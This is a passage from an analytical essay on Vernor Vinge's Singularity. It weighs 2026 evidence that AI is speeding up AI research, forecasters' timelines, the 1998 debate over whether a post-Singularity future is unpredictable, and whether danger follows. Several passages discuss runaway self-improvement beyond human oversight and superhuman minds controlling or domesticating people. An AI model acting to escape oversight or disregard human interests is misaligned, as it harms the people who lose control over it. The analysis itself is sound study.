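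The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. They add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

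Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that capability jumped once and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Hanson might have liked that reading, but Mowshowitz thinks the data on unreleased models rule it out. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are quickly gaining abilities relevant to AI research, and warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

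A doubled pace is far from a hard takeoff. Its implications for the future depend on how research effort turns into progress. Cotra (2026) works through this step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If capability grows twice as fast and only the algorithms are responsible, they must be improving more than twice as fast as before. The figure is perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, assuming compute supplied between a third and a half of the earlier growth. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes four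 times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. She then adds Hanson's point that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. She guesses that AI now multiplies the researchers' labour by about ten. Staff at Anthropic informally put the figure at about twelve.

Cotra's argument gives some support to both sides of the 1998 dispute. If AI's help stayed at a factor of ten, progress would eventually fall back toward its old rate as discoveries became harder, which fits Hanson's reasoning. But better AI should give more help, and if that help grows fast enough, progress keeps accelerating. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

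Her assumption about experiments greatly changes the results of the model of generations. If designers become twice as fast but have no more computing power for experiments, discovery speeds up only by the square root of 2, about 1.41. With *d* at 1, the series still converges, but to 41 months instead of 24. In the middle case, with *d* at 1.5, the series no longer converges, and the runaway becomes a slowdown in which each generation takes 6% longer than the one before. Companies do keep adding computing power, which works against the slowdown.

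AI researchers often discuss this as a question about returns to research effort. If capability feeds back into effort in proportion, progress accelerates when doubling the total effort more than doubles capability, and slows when it yields less. Cotra's square-root rule, which she offers as a very simple model, is an assumption about one part of this relationship. METR's finding is qualitative. Mowshowitz summarises it as no observed bottlenecks and no strong diminishing returns, and adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The public evidence therefore still lacks a measure of these returns that would settle the disagreement between Vinge and Hanson.

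Anthropic has also begun to publish the share of its research that AI performs, one of three measures proposed in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Claude models led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of users among researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

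These figures show how quickly researchers have adopted AI, but they don't translate directly into speed. If a project consists of fixed tasks done in sequence, and AI completes 26% of the work instantly, the project finishes only 1.35 times as fast. To multiply labour by ten, AI must also greatly speed up the work that people still lead.

### The forecasters of late 2026

Patel changed his mind about this within three months. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research suits current systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts, which AI rarely supplies, but AI companies mainly want methods that work, and a machine can find many by persistently testing and combining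 known ideas. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A researcher friend told him that people could have invented it two years earlier.

Klainerman accepts that some systems improve parts of their own machinery. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, repeatedly rewrites its own coding software, and some of the changes make it better at making further changes. But he thinks the important advances are of another kind. He compares such self-improvement with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but still can't get them to sustain one another. He also asks what objective a machine could have optimised to discover calculus or general relativity, and he expects humans to keep making the fundamental changes in AI design for the foreseeable future.

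Klainerman's comparison counts more against a self-sustaining runaway than against a surge. METR found faster progress at a company where people still direct the research, so acceleration evidently doesn't require full autonomy. But as long as some necessary step depends on people, they limit the pace. The disagreement with Patel therefore depends on how often AI research needs a new concept of the kind Klainerman describes. Patel's transformer example only partly supports his case, because it shows that people could have combined the available ideas sooner, not that a machine would have recognised which combination mattered.

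Other forecasters disagree less than their reputations suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that either figure called for serious planning. Erdil considers an early explosion a real possibility even though his median date for full automation is 2040. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is more alarmed about the near term. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

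These numbers are judgements, and the public evidence can't yet settle which is best. They show how far the debate has moved since 1998, when Hanson described Vinge's timing as a radical claim that few people endorsed. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that in September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) has become sceptical that discussions of AI safety should centre on such an event.

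Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff but did not say how anyone might bring one about. Some AI developers now treat the speed of takeoff as something they could control. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, that companies adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One candidate for setting the limits is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss alone could miss some of the abilities that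 speed up AI research.

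## In what sense is the future beyond that point unpredictable?

A slower takeoff would give people more time to watch and adjust, but Vinge also had a reason for doubting prediction that doesn't depend on speed. He thought that once the minds directing events are no longer human, we can't use our knowledge of how humans behave to predict what happens next. He stated this conclusion in several ways between 1983 and 1998, some much stronger than others, and an argument that supports one version may not support another.

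### From a novelist's difficulty to a claim about knowledge

The claim began as a difficulty in Vinge's work as a science fiction writer. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out what a technology would lead to and set their stories in that future, but they cannot work out the choices of a character far more intelligent than themselves. In the 1983 *Omni* column, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, Vinge wrote that the Singularity "makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible". In the 1993 essay, he wrote that galactic empires had once seemed a post-human subject and that even interplanetary ones now did.

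Vinge avoided the problem in his fiction by changing the physics. In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the galaxy has zones that limit how far minds and machines can develop. In the "Slow Zone", technical progress levels off after a few hundred years, so readers can still follow the people there. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More calls the zones a clever way to keep writing science fiction despite the Singularity.

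A novelist's difficulty in imagining the future is weak evidence that the future is unpredictable, because novelists need much more detail than forecasters do. A forecaster may be content to say that a civilisation will use more energy, while a novelist has to know who controls the supply and what they quarrel about. A July 1998 message with the subject line *Re: The Singularity* makes a related distinction. Its author remarks that science-fiction writers are always wrong about the future, and that this is not a problem for them unless they can't imagine any possibilities at all.

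Vinge's 1983 comparison of the transition to the centre of a black hole suggests a more careful version of the claim. Einstein's theory of gravity still works at a black hole's event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return, but it breaks down at the centre, where physicists need a better theory. In his 1998 reply to critics, Vinge explained that he had this breakdown in mind: "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. The explanation fits the 1993 essay, which calls the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded". It does not fit the phrase "completely unknowable" in his 1995 interview with *Wired*, because somebody may find a better model after one fails, which would be impossible for something unknowable.

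### Weak and strong superhumanity

How much becomes unpredictable depends on what kind of mind takes over. A weakly superhuman mind differs from a human one only in speed. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks at a million times human speed. At that rate, one day in the outside world would allow about 2,700 years of thought. Nobody could keep up with such a mind, but a person with enough time could have had all its thoughts. Vinge expected it to "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time.

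Vinge found strong superhumanity harder to describe, so he used the example of a speeded-up dog that never arrives at a human insight. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. So the structure of a mind limits what it can reach, no matter how long it runs. By analogy, there may be ideas that people could never reach, however much time they had. This analogy depends on superhuman minds standing to people as people stand to dogs, which Vinge's critics disputed.

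The essay also describes some features of strong superhumanity. People now exchange thoughts through speech and writing, which carry far less information than moves within a brain. Vinge expected superhuman minds to communicate at variable rates, some far higher than speech. With a fast enough link, it becomes unclear where one mind ends and the next begins. Pieces of a self could be copied or merged, and a self could grow to work on a hard problem and shrink afterwards. Many familiar ideas rest on assumptions that would then fail. For example, elections are based on the assumption that voters can't multiply quickly, and prison sentences on the assumption that the person being punished is the one who committed the crime.

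Vinge described what post-human minds might be like in a short essay for the 1996 British national science-fiction convention, which he attached to his 1998 reply. Bacteria swap genes across a huge range of types, so even a losing strain may contribute to later solutions. Companies merge, split and change size, and the knowledge of a failed company often survives in others. He imagined post-human minds competing in the same way, with billions of linked processors forming large selves for a complex task and then breaking up into smaller ones, perhaps of merely human size. He introduced the piece as one "possible flavor of unknowability", followed by a *sic* and a smiley. The joke is fair, because anyone who can describe what the unknowable might be like is no longer using the word literally.

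### Four readings

Vinge's various phrases support at least four different claims.

| Reading | What people could not do | Vinge's nearest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Total ignorance | Know anything about the world after the Singularity | "completely unknowable" (1995) |
| Lost detail | Foresee particular actions and events | the "opaque wall" facing writers of "specific stories" (1993) |
| Failed models | Rely on present theories and trends | "our models must be discarded" (1993) |
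| Incomprehension | Understand that world even if someone patiently explained it | a goldfish that stays "permanently clueless" (1997) |

Prediction and understanding don't always go together. Meteorologists understand thunderstorms well but can't predict details such as where lightning will strike a month from now. A dog can predict when its owner will come home without understanding what a job is.

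The main test of these claims came in 1998. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the singularity because conversations about the subject wandered too much to examine any part of it closely. Thirteen people commented, Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on an email list for two weeks in September. Vinge noticed that people he had talked to before had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's, while the commentators mostly accepted that this was possible and attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

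### Could people know nothing at all?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people used "the singularity" for at least three separate ideas. He called them Verticality, a near-vertical rise in the pace of progress; Superintelligence, the creation of minds greater than ours; and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear which belonged to the definition. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and people could still foresee a good deal, there would have been no singularity or Vinge would have been wrong about its nature. He considered this a purely verbal question but still worth settling. He thought it unfortunate that some people had built Unpredictability into the definition, because it created "a mental block".

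He also pointed out that the claim is a strong one, because it holds that knowledge of the later world can't be had, not just that we have little of it. If that were so, nobody would have a reason to steer events. As a counterexample, he predicted that a superintelligence would send out a wave of colonisation in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superhuman agents competed, he expected that people could predict some of their behaviour through economic reasoning. He thought people might foresee much more if they knew what values the builders would give their creation.

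Bostrom's bold forecast of a colonisation wave assumes that a superintelligence would want as much space as it could get. In reply to another commentator, Vinge suggested that such minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. He had also suggested that alien civilisations might be too strange for people to interact with, which would explain why nobody has detected any. Bostrom's forecast could therefore be wrong, but this is an ordinary dispute in which each side can give reasons based on motives and physics. On the total-ignorance reading, no such reasons should exist.

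The physicist Michael Nielsen made a stronger argument. He wrote that calling an event predictable means only that some outcomes deserve a higher probability than others. The result of the 1996 American presidential election was not certain in advance, but the evidence strongly favoured Bill Clinton over Bob Dole. People can make the same kind of judgement about a world of superhuman machines, starting by ruling things out. Relativity gives strong reason to think that no signal will ever travel faster than light. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. So people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be.

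Nielsen also took examples from computer science. One is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing a logical circuit's output from a compressed description of the circuit. A short description can stand for an astronomically large circuit, and mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence. Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity any goal a human could state and objectively measure might be attainable, but he agreed that Nielsen had shown some clear goals that would not be.

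These limits leave most of the interesting questions open, as Nielsen admitted. The speed of light, for example, does not determine who will own the land. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about later social, political and economic institutions, since forecasters do badly with the existing ones.

Finney (1998) argued that people might correctly foresee the aspects of post-human behaviour that fit their own concepts, and miss everything else. He started from the common claim that a post-human mind will be to a human as a human is to an insect, and asked what insects can predict. A butterfly doesn't understand anything, but its instincts amount to a model of the world in which people are large animals to avoid, and this lets it predict people quite well. Lice and cockroaches have predicted people even better.

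Vinge's comparison with insects is less reassuring than he made it sound. Insects acquired their model of humans through a very long period of natural selection alongside large animals, and it fails when humans do something new, such as spraying insecticide. People facing superhuman minds would have no such history, although, unlike insects, they can reason about a danger before meeting it.

The reading that we can know nothing about the future beyond that point is therefore the easiest of the four to reject, and Vinge's essay also contradicts it. He wrote that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, and he went on to make several.

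### What a proof of unpredictability proves

The claim that people cannot foresee the details is much easier to defend. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict, precisely and consistently, the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. He gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

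The proof works only against someone who claims to predict every decision. Even a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when the rules allow only one. The argument also assumes that a person can predict a mind only by matching its intelligence. Someone of ordinary intelligence could run a copy of the machine and read off the answer, though that means creating the thing whose behaviour they hoped to know in advance. Yampolskiy has a partial answer in Stephen Wolfram's argument that the only way to learn what some programs do is to run them.

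Even then, rough forecasts may be possible. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some processes with no shortcut at the level of individual cells are predictable at the level of large-scale patterns. Yampolskiy also accepts that people can predict a superintelligence better than chance, and he includes Bostrom's and Nielsen's objections among his examples of what people may be able to foresee. His defence of unpredictability is therefore compatible with most of what Vinge's critics said.

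Yampolskiy adds that unpredictability comes in degrees, and he suggests measuring it by Bayesian surprise, the size of the change in an observer's beliefs when the outcome becomes known. Suppose a spectator at a chess game thinks 32 moves are equally likely. On learning which one the player chose, the spectator gains five bits of information, because 2⁵ = 32. A better-informed spectator who had given that move a probability of one half gains only one bit. On the total-ignorance reading, every spectator would gain the full five bits, but in practice study can reduce the surprise.

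Vinge's rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence is more doubtful. A strong chess player's moves are sometimes easier to predict than a beginner's, because good moves more often have an obvious reason. Greater intelligence can even make the result more predictable, as when the makers of a chess program expect it to win without knowing which moves it will make.

### Would an explanation help?

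Vinge's best-known argument that people could not understand the future beyond the Singularity comes from a 1997 interview, which More reprints in part. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to 1997, Vinge said, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and he would probably love it. The same explanation would teach a goldfish nothing. In Vinge's analogy, people can understand the results of technical progress so far, as Twain could, but after the Singularity they would be like the goldfish.

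Hanson replied that the goldfish fails because it seems unable to think abstractly at all, a limit that people do not share. In his view the great step in evolution was general language, which lets humans express and pass on an enormous range of claims. He rejected the idea that every creature is baffled by those more intelligent than itself. He argued that even simple computer systems could take in almost anything if someone spelled it out in enough detail. Groups of people already understand things that no member understands alone. He thought that existing sciences of the mind could say a good deal about minds more capable than ours, and he pointed out that Vinge had used those sciences to work out how strange future minds might be. He saw our view of the future fading "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall as Vinge had claimed.

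Damien Sullivan, another commentator, based a similar argument on universal computation. A universal machine can carry out any computation another computer can, given enough time and memory. People seem able to do the same by following instructions and keeping notes. If so, Sullivan argued, a superhuman mind differs from a human one as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with four kilobytes, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He accepted that some ideas might be too large for a human memory to hold.

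Universality guarantees less than Sullivan wanted. A clerk could carry out a chess program's instructions by hand and arrive at its moves without understanding the plan behind them. At one step a second, the clerk would also need about 32,000 years to reproduce what a machine running at a trillion steps a second does in one second. Sullivan's argument removes an absolute barrier but leaves a practical one, which may be just as effective when events move faster than people can work through the steps.

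Hanson's version is better because it concerns explanations, which leave things out. Twain would not need a circuit diagram to grasp what a telephone network is for. Some superhuman ideas may not shorten this way, so that every accurate account of them is too long for a person to follow. Nobody in 1998 had a good argument either way. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only considerations that gave him an intuition.

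Vinge even described a kind of superhuman that people could understand fairly well. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no larger than a person's. A vast number of unconscious processes would sift information and pass suggestions up to it. The superhuman would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge said he had found this more level-headed picture increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

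Bostrom allowed that one aspect of post-humans might remain incomprehensible to us even if it were explained. If they filled the universe with the greatest possible pleasure, people could predict this correctly and understand it in the abstract, yet have no idea what those experiences feel like. In that sense, he wrote, post-humans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

### Which models would fail?

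The remaining reading, that present models stop applying, best fits Vinge's own account of the word "singularity". How plausible it is depends on which models are meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an enthusiastic believer in the Singularity, gave the most sweeping answer in 1998. He wrote that people's background assumptions ultimately rest on evolution, the large-scale laws of physics and the game theory of mortals, and that "none of these principles survive".

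For physics this is an exaggeration. A superintelligence might rearrange all the matter on Earth, but the underlying laws and Nielsen's limits would still apply to it. It is less clear whether game theory would still apply. It applies when several agents have conflicting aims, and Yudkowsky doubted that there would be conflicting goals, scarce resources or more than one agent. Bostrom also suspected that there might be only one. Economic models could therefore still work if there were many rival superhumans but be useless if there were only one, and people can know this in advance.

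Models of everyday human life might still hold in some areas. Nielsen observed that humans and bacteria can both claim to dominate the Earth because they mostly don't compete for the same things. If superhuman machines likewise wanted different things from humans, large areas of human life might go on much as before and be as predictable as they are now. Vinge found the comparison especially interesting and thought such coexistence plausible, but he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain stuck in the human domain.

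The merging and splitting of minds would undermine social theories the most, but Sullivan thought people had already experienced something similar. In the September discussion he described the modern economy as an ocean of human minds in which large organisations form for a project and then dissolve. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. The head of an aircraft company makes decisions based on more information than any individual could process. Sullivan argued that direct links between brains would transform what it is to be an individual, but that the type of process above the individual level would stay the same.

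He was right that economists have useful theories about organisations that grow, merge and break up. But those theories assume that the people inside remain separate people after a merger, with their own wages and loyalties. If the workers themselves could merge, a theory of companies would lose its explanation of why people work. So the models most at risk are those that depend on fixed facts about human beings, such as how fast they think, how long they take to raise and train, and what separates one person from another.

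### What Vinge conceded, and what remains

In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that creating superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this milder position "still very credible" and said his intuition still supported the strong version.

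Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on the future of technology, had complained that people ended many discussions by saying that nobody can predict anything after the singularity, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God. Hanson reported that Vinge's fans regularly scolded people who tried to analyse the later world, and he begged Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge did not quite do so, but he answered that he liked such speculation himself and thought it could matter a great deal.

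Early in the September discussion, Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he was puzzled that Vinge still liked the word. Less than two weeks later, he complained that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, a summary of Vinge's 2007 talk on futures without a Singularity, Brand still describes the other side of the event as unknowable.

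Hanson's complaint understates the weaker claim, which implies not only that big changes are coming but also that forecasts will go wrong wherever they treat human limits as fixed. For example, a forecast of medical progress based on the number of trained researchers depends on researchers taking decades to grow up and learn, so it would fail early. A forecast based on the speed of light would still hold. The claim also gives a reason to use wide margins of error and revise forecasts often.

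If understanding declines only by degrees, effort can recover some of it, so unpredictability is no reason to stop asking about the future. Mitchell Porter, another commentator, suggested listing the questions on which different scenarios disagree and making a table of every combination of answers, so that each empty cell would point to a future nobody had yet thought through. Vinge liked this idea and said that a science-fiction writer could find stories in almost every cell. He had also begun to name symptoms that would show which scenario was coming true. Neither method would be useful to someone who believed the future was completely unknowable.

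### The "event horizon" school

Yudkowsky (2007) divides thinking about the Singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up further progress. Its strong claim is that this progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The Intelligence Explosion school follows Good, and its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence sets off more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the Event Horizon. Its core claim is that minds greater than ours will make the future weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind of equal or greater intelligence could tell what a superhuman one will do.

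Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, requires predicting what supposedly unpredictable minds will do.

Vinge's essay has the same conflict. To argue for runaway progress, Vinge had to predict that superhuman minds would create still more intelligent minds, and do it faster each time. If people could know nothing about such minds, they could not predict this, because the new minds might lose interest in building successors or decide that it was unwise. Vinge can hold both premises only if unpredictability means something weaker than total ignorance. His retreat in 1998 therefore helped the essay's argument as well as answering an objection.

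The name of the school is slightly unfair to Vinge, who compared the words "horizon" and "singularity" at the end of the September discussion and preferred "singularity". Other participants had argued that the limit of foresight moves as people advance, so nobody ever reaches it. Vinge agreed that "horizon" would be the right word for a person who became superhuman along the way. But the word reminded him of earlier technical revolutions, which people had absorbed without becoming something else, and it suggested that the same person would arrive on the far side. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. The child includes everything the embryo was, but he found it odd to say that the embryo had merely moved past its horizon.

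In the blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, used the horizon image with a different meaning: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman added that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that things were so far "much less weird" than it seemed they should be. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, takes the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Used this way, it marks a point of no return rather than a limit on what anyone can predict.

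That remark is not evidence against Vinge, because he expected the break to come when superhuman intelligence arrived, not during the approach. In 1993 he predicted that the notion would become "a commonplace" as the Singularity came nearer, and that the event might still be a great surprise. The first prediction has largely come true. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that comments by two AI leaders had drawn fresh attention to the singularity, a term that people once associated mostly with science fiction. One of them, Altman, said that for the first time in more than a decade he was thinking about what would come after superintelligence.

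## Does danger follow from unpredictability?

A world run by superhuman minds could be almost entirely unpredictable to people and still turn out well for them. So when Vinge asked how bad the post-human era could be and answered "pretty bad", he needed a premise beyond unpredictability. He never stated one, but there are several candidates.

### What could fill the gap?

Danger might follow from unpredictability because most possible worlds are bad for humans. People need breathable air, a narrow range of temperatures, a steady supply of food and much else. Suppose human life depends on ten such conditions, and superhuman minds rearrange the world without regard to any of them. If each condition independently has a 90% chance of surviving the changes, the chance that all ten survive is about 35%. If each has a 50% chance, it is less than one in a thousand.

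These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how indifference alone could kill people. Aquarium keepers hold the water's temperature and salt level within narrow limits because they want live fish. Whether superhuman minds would take similar care to keep people alive depends on what those minds want, and our ignorance of what they want doesn't make indifference likely. Vinge did not argue this way. He named extinction as a possibility without estimating its probability.

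Another view is that losing control is a harm in itself, even if everything else goes well. Citizens of a kindly dictatorship may live comfortably and still lack something they are entitled to. Vinge's essay comes close to this view in places. He described the runaway as "beyond any hope of control", and in his best case the people who stay unaltered might be given at least the appearance of being masters. But he was less troubled by humanity's passing from centre stage than by the Singularity's contradiction of some of our deepest ideas about what it is to be someone.

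Caution might also fill the gap between unpredictability and danger. If people can't tell how an irreversible step will turn out, perhaps they should not take it. This advice is useful only if they can hold back, which Vinge's competition claim denies. It also assumes that the possible losses outweigh the possible gains, and Vinge's best case included lives as long as the universe can be made to last. Finally, it assumes that holding back is safe. The novelist David Brin, one of the 1998 commentators, thought the alternative to a singularity "simply too awful to accept", because weapons of mass destruction were spreading to smaller groups and only a rapid growth in wisdom could keep pace. Vinge agreed that self-destruction was quite plausible, and added that his own version of the Singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity as a side effect. With danger on both paths, people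 can't choose between them by caution alone. The only trace of this caution in the 1993 essay is Vinge's remark that he might be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

### Steering without knowledge

Bostrom objected in 1998 that total ignorance would leave nobody a reason to steer events, and this objection also counts against the essay's advice. Vinge urged people to use their freedom to set "initial conditions" that make events less hostile, but someone who knows nothing about how those conditions affect events can't choose the safer ones.

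Vinge's comparison with an avalanche assumes more knowledge than that. A person who starts an avalanche can't say where each stone will land, but knows that the snow will go downhill and can choose a slope with no village below it. The advice therefore makes sense only on the weaker readings of "unpredictable", which let people foresee some things in outline. It also requires knowing which choices would lead to harm, and Vinge relied on analogies for that.

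### Rabbits, whales and livestock

Vinge's remark that humans are not the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees supports a conclusion about control but gives little evidence about harm. Neither robins nor rabbits control people, yet people put out food for robins and shoot rabbits. To get from control to harm, Vinge asked readers to think of "the different ways we relate to animals".

Those ways differ a great deal. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025), which uses the relation between humans and animals as a model of the risk from superintelligence, lists domestication, experimentation, companionship and consumption. The paper proposes a "Shepherd Test", which an AI would pass if it recognised and avoided the ethical risks of domesticating humans, such as manipulating their preferences or restricting their freedom. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has expressed a similar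 worry. He would prefer an Earth not densely populated with machines that feel about humans as most humans feel about cows and sheep.

This kind of analogy holds only as far as the motives match. People keep cows and sheep for meat, milk and wool, and a machine has no use for any of these from a human body. Vinge partly conceded this when he called some of the crude physical abuses implausible. Machines might still want human labour, but Vinge did not expect that to last. When the novelist Gregory Benford argued in 1998 that those who went through the Singularity would still depend on everyone else for physical necessities, Vinge replied that they would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

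Wild animals are then a closer comparison than livestock. People harm them mostly by taking the land they live on, often without any ill will. This version of the analogy requires a conflict over resources but not cruelty. Vinge mentioned a scenario of Moravec's in which old-style humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition goes on elsewhere. That would be more like a nature reserve. To choose between these comparisons, one would have to know what the machines want and how much room they need.

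The evidence is also very thin. Humans are the only species on Earth to have become far more intelligent than all the others, and they evolved as hunters. Their terrible treatment of animals refutes the claim that greater intelligence guarantees kindness, but we can't infer from it how often a large gap in intelligence would lead to harm.

Vinge gave a different kind of reason in a parenthesis, which he did not develop. He borrowed from Drexler's writing on nanotechnology the idea that governments with machines that can do everything might decide they no longer need citizens. Rulers have to treat people tolerably well partly because they depend on them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and such machines would end that dependence. Drexler's suggestion requires no claim about incomprehensible minds, because the governments could be entirely human.

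### Human-like minds as components

Vinge thought that extinction might not be the scariest possibility. A post-human world would still have many jobs for minds of roughly human ability, such as running independent devices or handling the lower functions of a larger mind. He drew on the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's idea of a "Society of Mind", in which a mind is made up of many simpler agents, and suggested that a strongly superhuman mind might have some very competent parts. Some of these human-level minds might only process signals, and Vinge thought they would be more like whales than humans. Others might be very human-like, but with a "dedication" that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. Even if none of them were flesh and blood, they might be the closest thing to humans left in that world.

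This is better than the comparison with livestock, because the larger mind has work for such beings and so has a reason to keep them. It describes a horror only if the components are conscious and their lives are bad, and Vinge did not discuss either condition. By 1998 he found it increasingly plausible that most of what goes on in a superhuman would be unconscious, as it is in a person. In that case many of the components would feel nothing. A conscious component designed to love its one task might not suffer either, although many people would think its makers had wronged it.

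### Good's Meta-Golden Rule

Even if superhuman minds related to people as people relate to animals, a moral rule might still protect people. Vinge attributed such a rule to I. J. Good and paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find the source, and he asked readers for help in his bibliography. The shorter version of Vinge's essay omits the rule from its passage on animals.

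Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends did not believe in it because the game-theoretic payoff was "so hard to articulate". Ordinary reciprocity gives both sides a reason to behave well because each can reward or punish the other, but a rabbit can do neither to a person. This seems to recommend what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "Tin Rule", the policy of being good to your superiors and doing as you like to your inferiors. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) points out that following this rule is risky because the inferiors may become superiors and retaliate. That risk gives people a selfish reason to treat machines well while machines are weaker, but it gives a superintelligence much less reason to treat people well, since it has little reason to expect people to overtake it.

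Decision theory suggests a possible benefit. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, develops an idea Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. If two agents reason alike, one's choice is evidence of the other's, even when neither can influence the other. Oesterheld imagines a long line of participants who can't communicate and don't know their places in it. Each can give $5 to the next person at no cost, or take $2 instead. Nobody can repay the person before them. But if a participant gives, the person before them has probably reasoned the same way and given too.

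How much this is worth depends on how alike the participants are:

| Chance that the person above makes the same choice | Expected money if you give | Expected money if you take |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| 80% | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| 70% | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $4.50 |

Above 70%, giving has the higher expected payoff, which supports the Meta-Golden Rule for anyone who accepts that evidence about another's choice is a reason to act. Many decision theorists don't accept this, because giving does not cause a superior to give.

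Even those who accept it face a difficulty that bears directly on superintelligence. If the participants know their places, the first has nobody above it and gains nothing by giving. The second can then expect nothing from the first, so it has no reason to give either, and the same reasoning applies down the line. Oesterheld thinks agents can escape this if they commit to giving before they learn their places. A machine that knew it was the most powerful mind in existence, and had made no such commitment, would be in the first participant's position. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives a reason to doubt that any machine could be sure it was the most powerful. He suggests that a "cosmic host" of other powerful beings may exist whose preferences amount to norms, and that people may have prudential as well as moral reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those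 norms. The likeness between minds may also be too weak to support the argument. *Superintelligent AIs*, which builds on Oesterheld's paper, notes that human minds may correlate much less with AIs than with other evolved minds, which would move the case toward the bottom row of the table.

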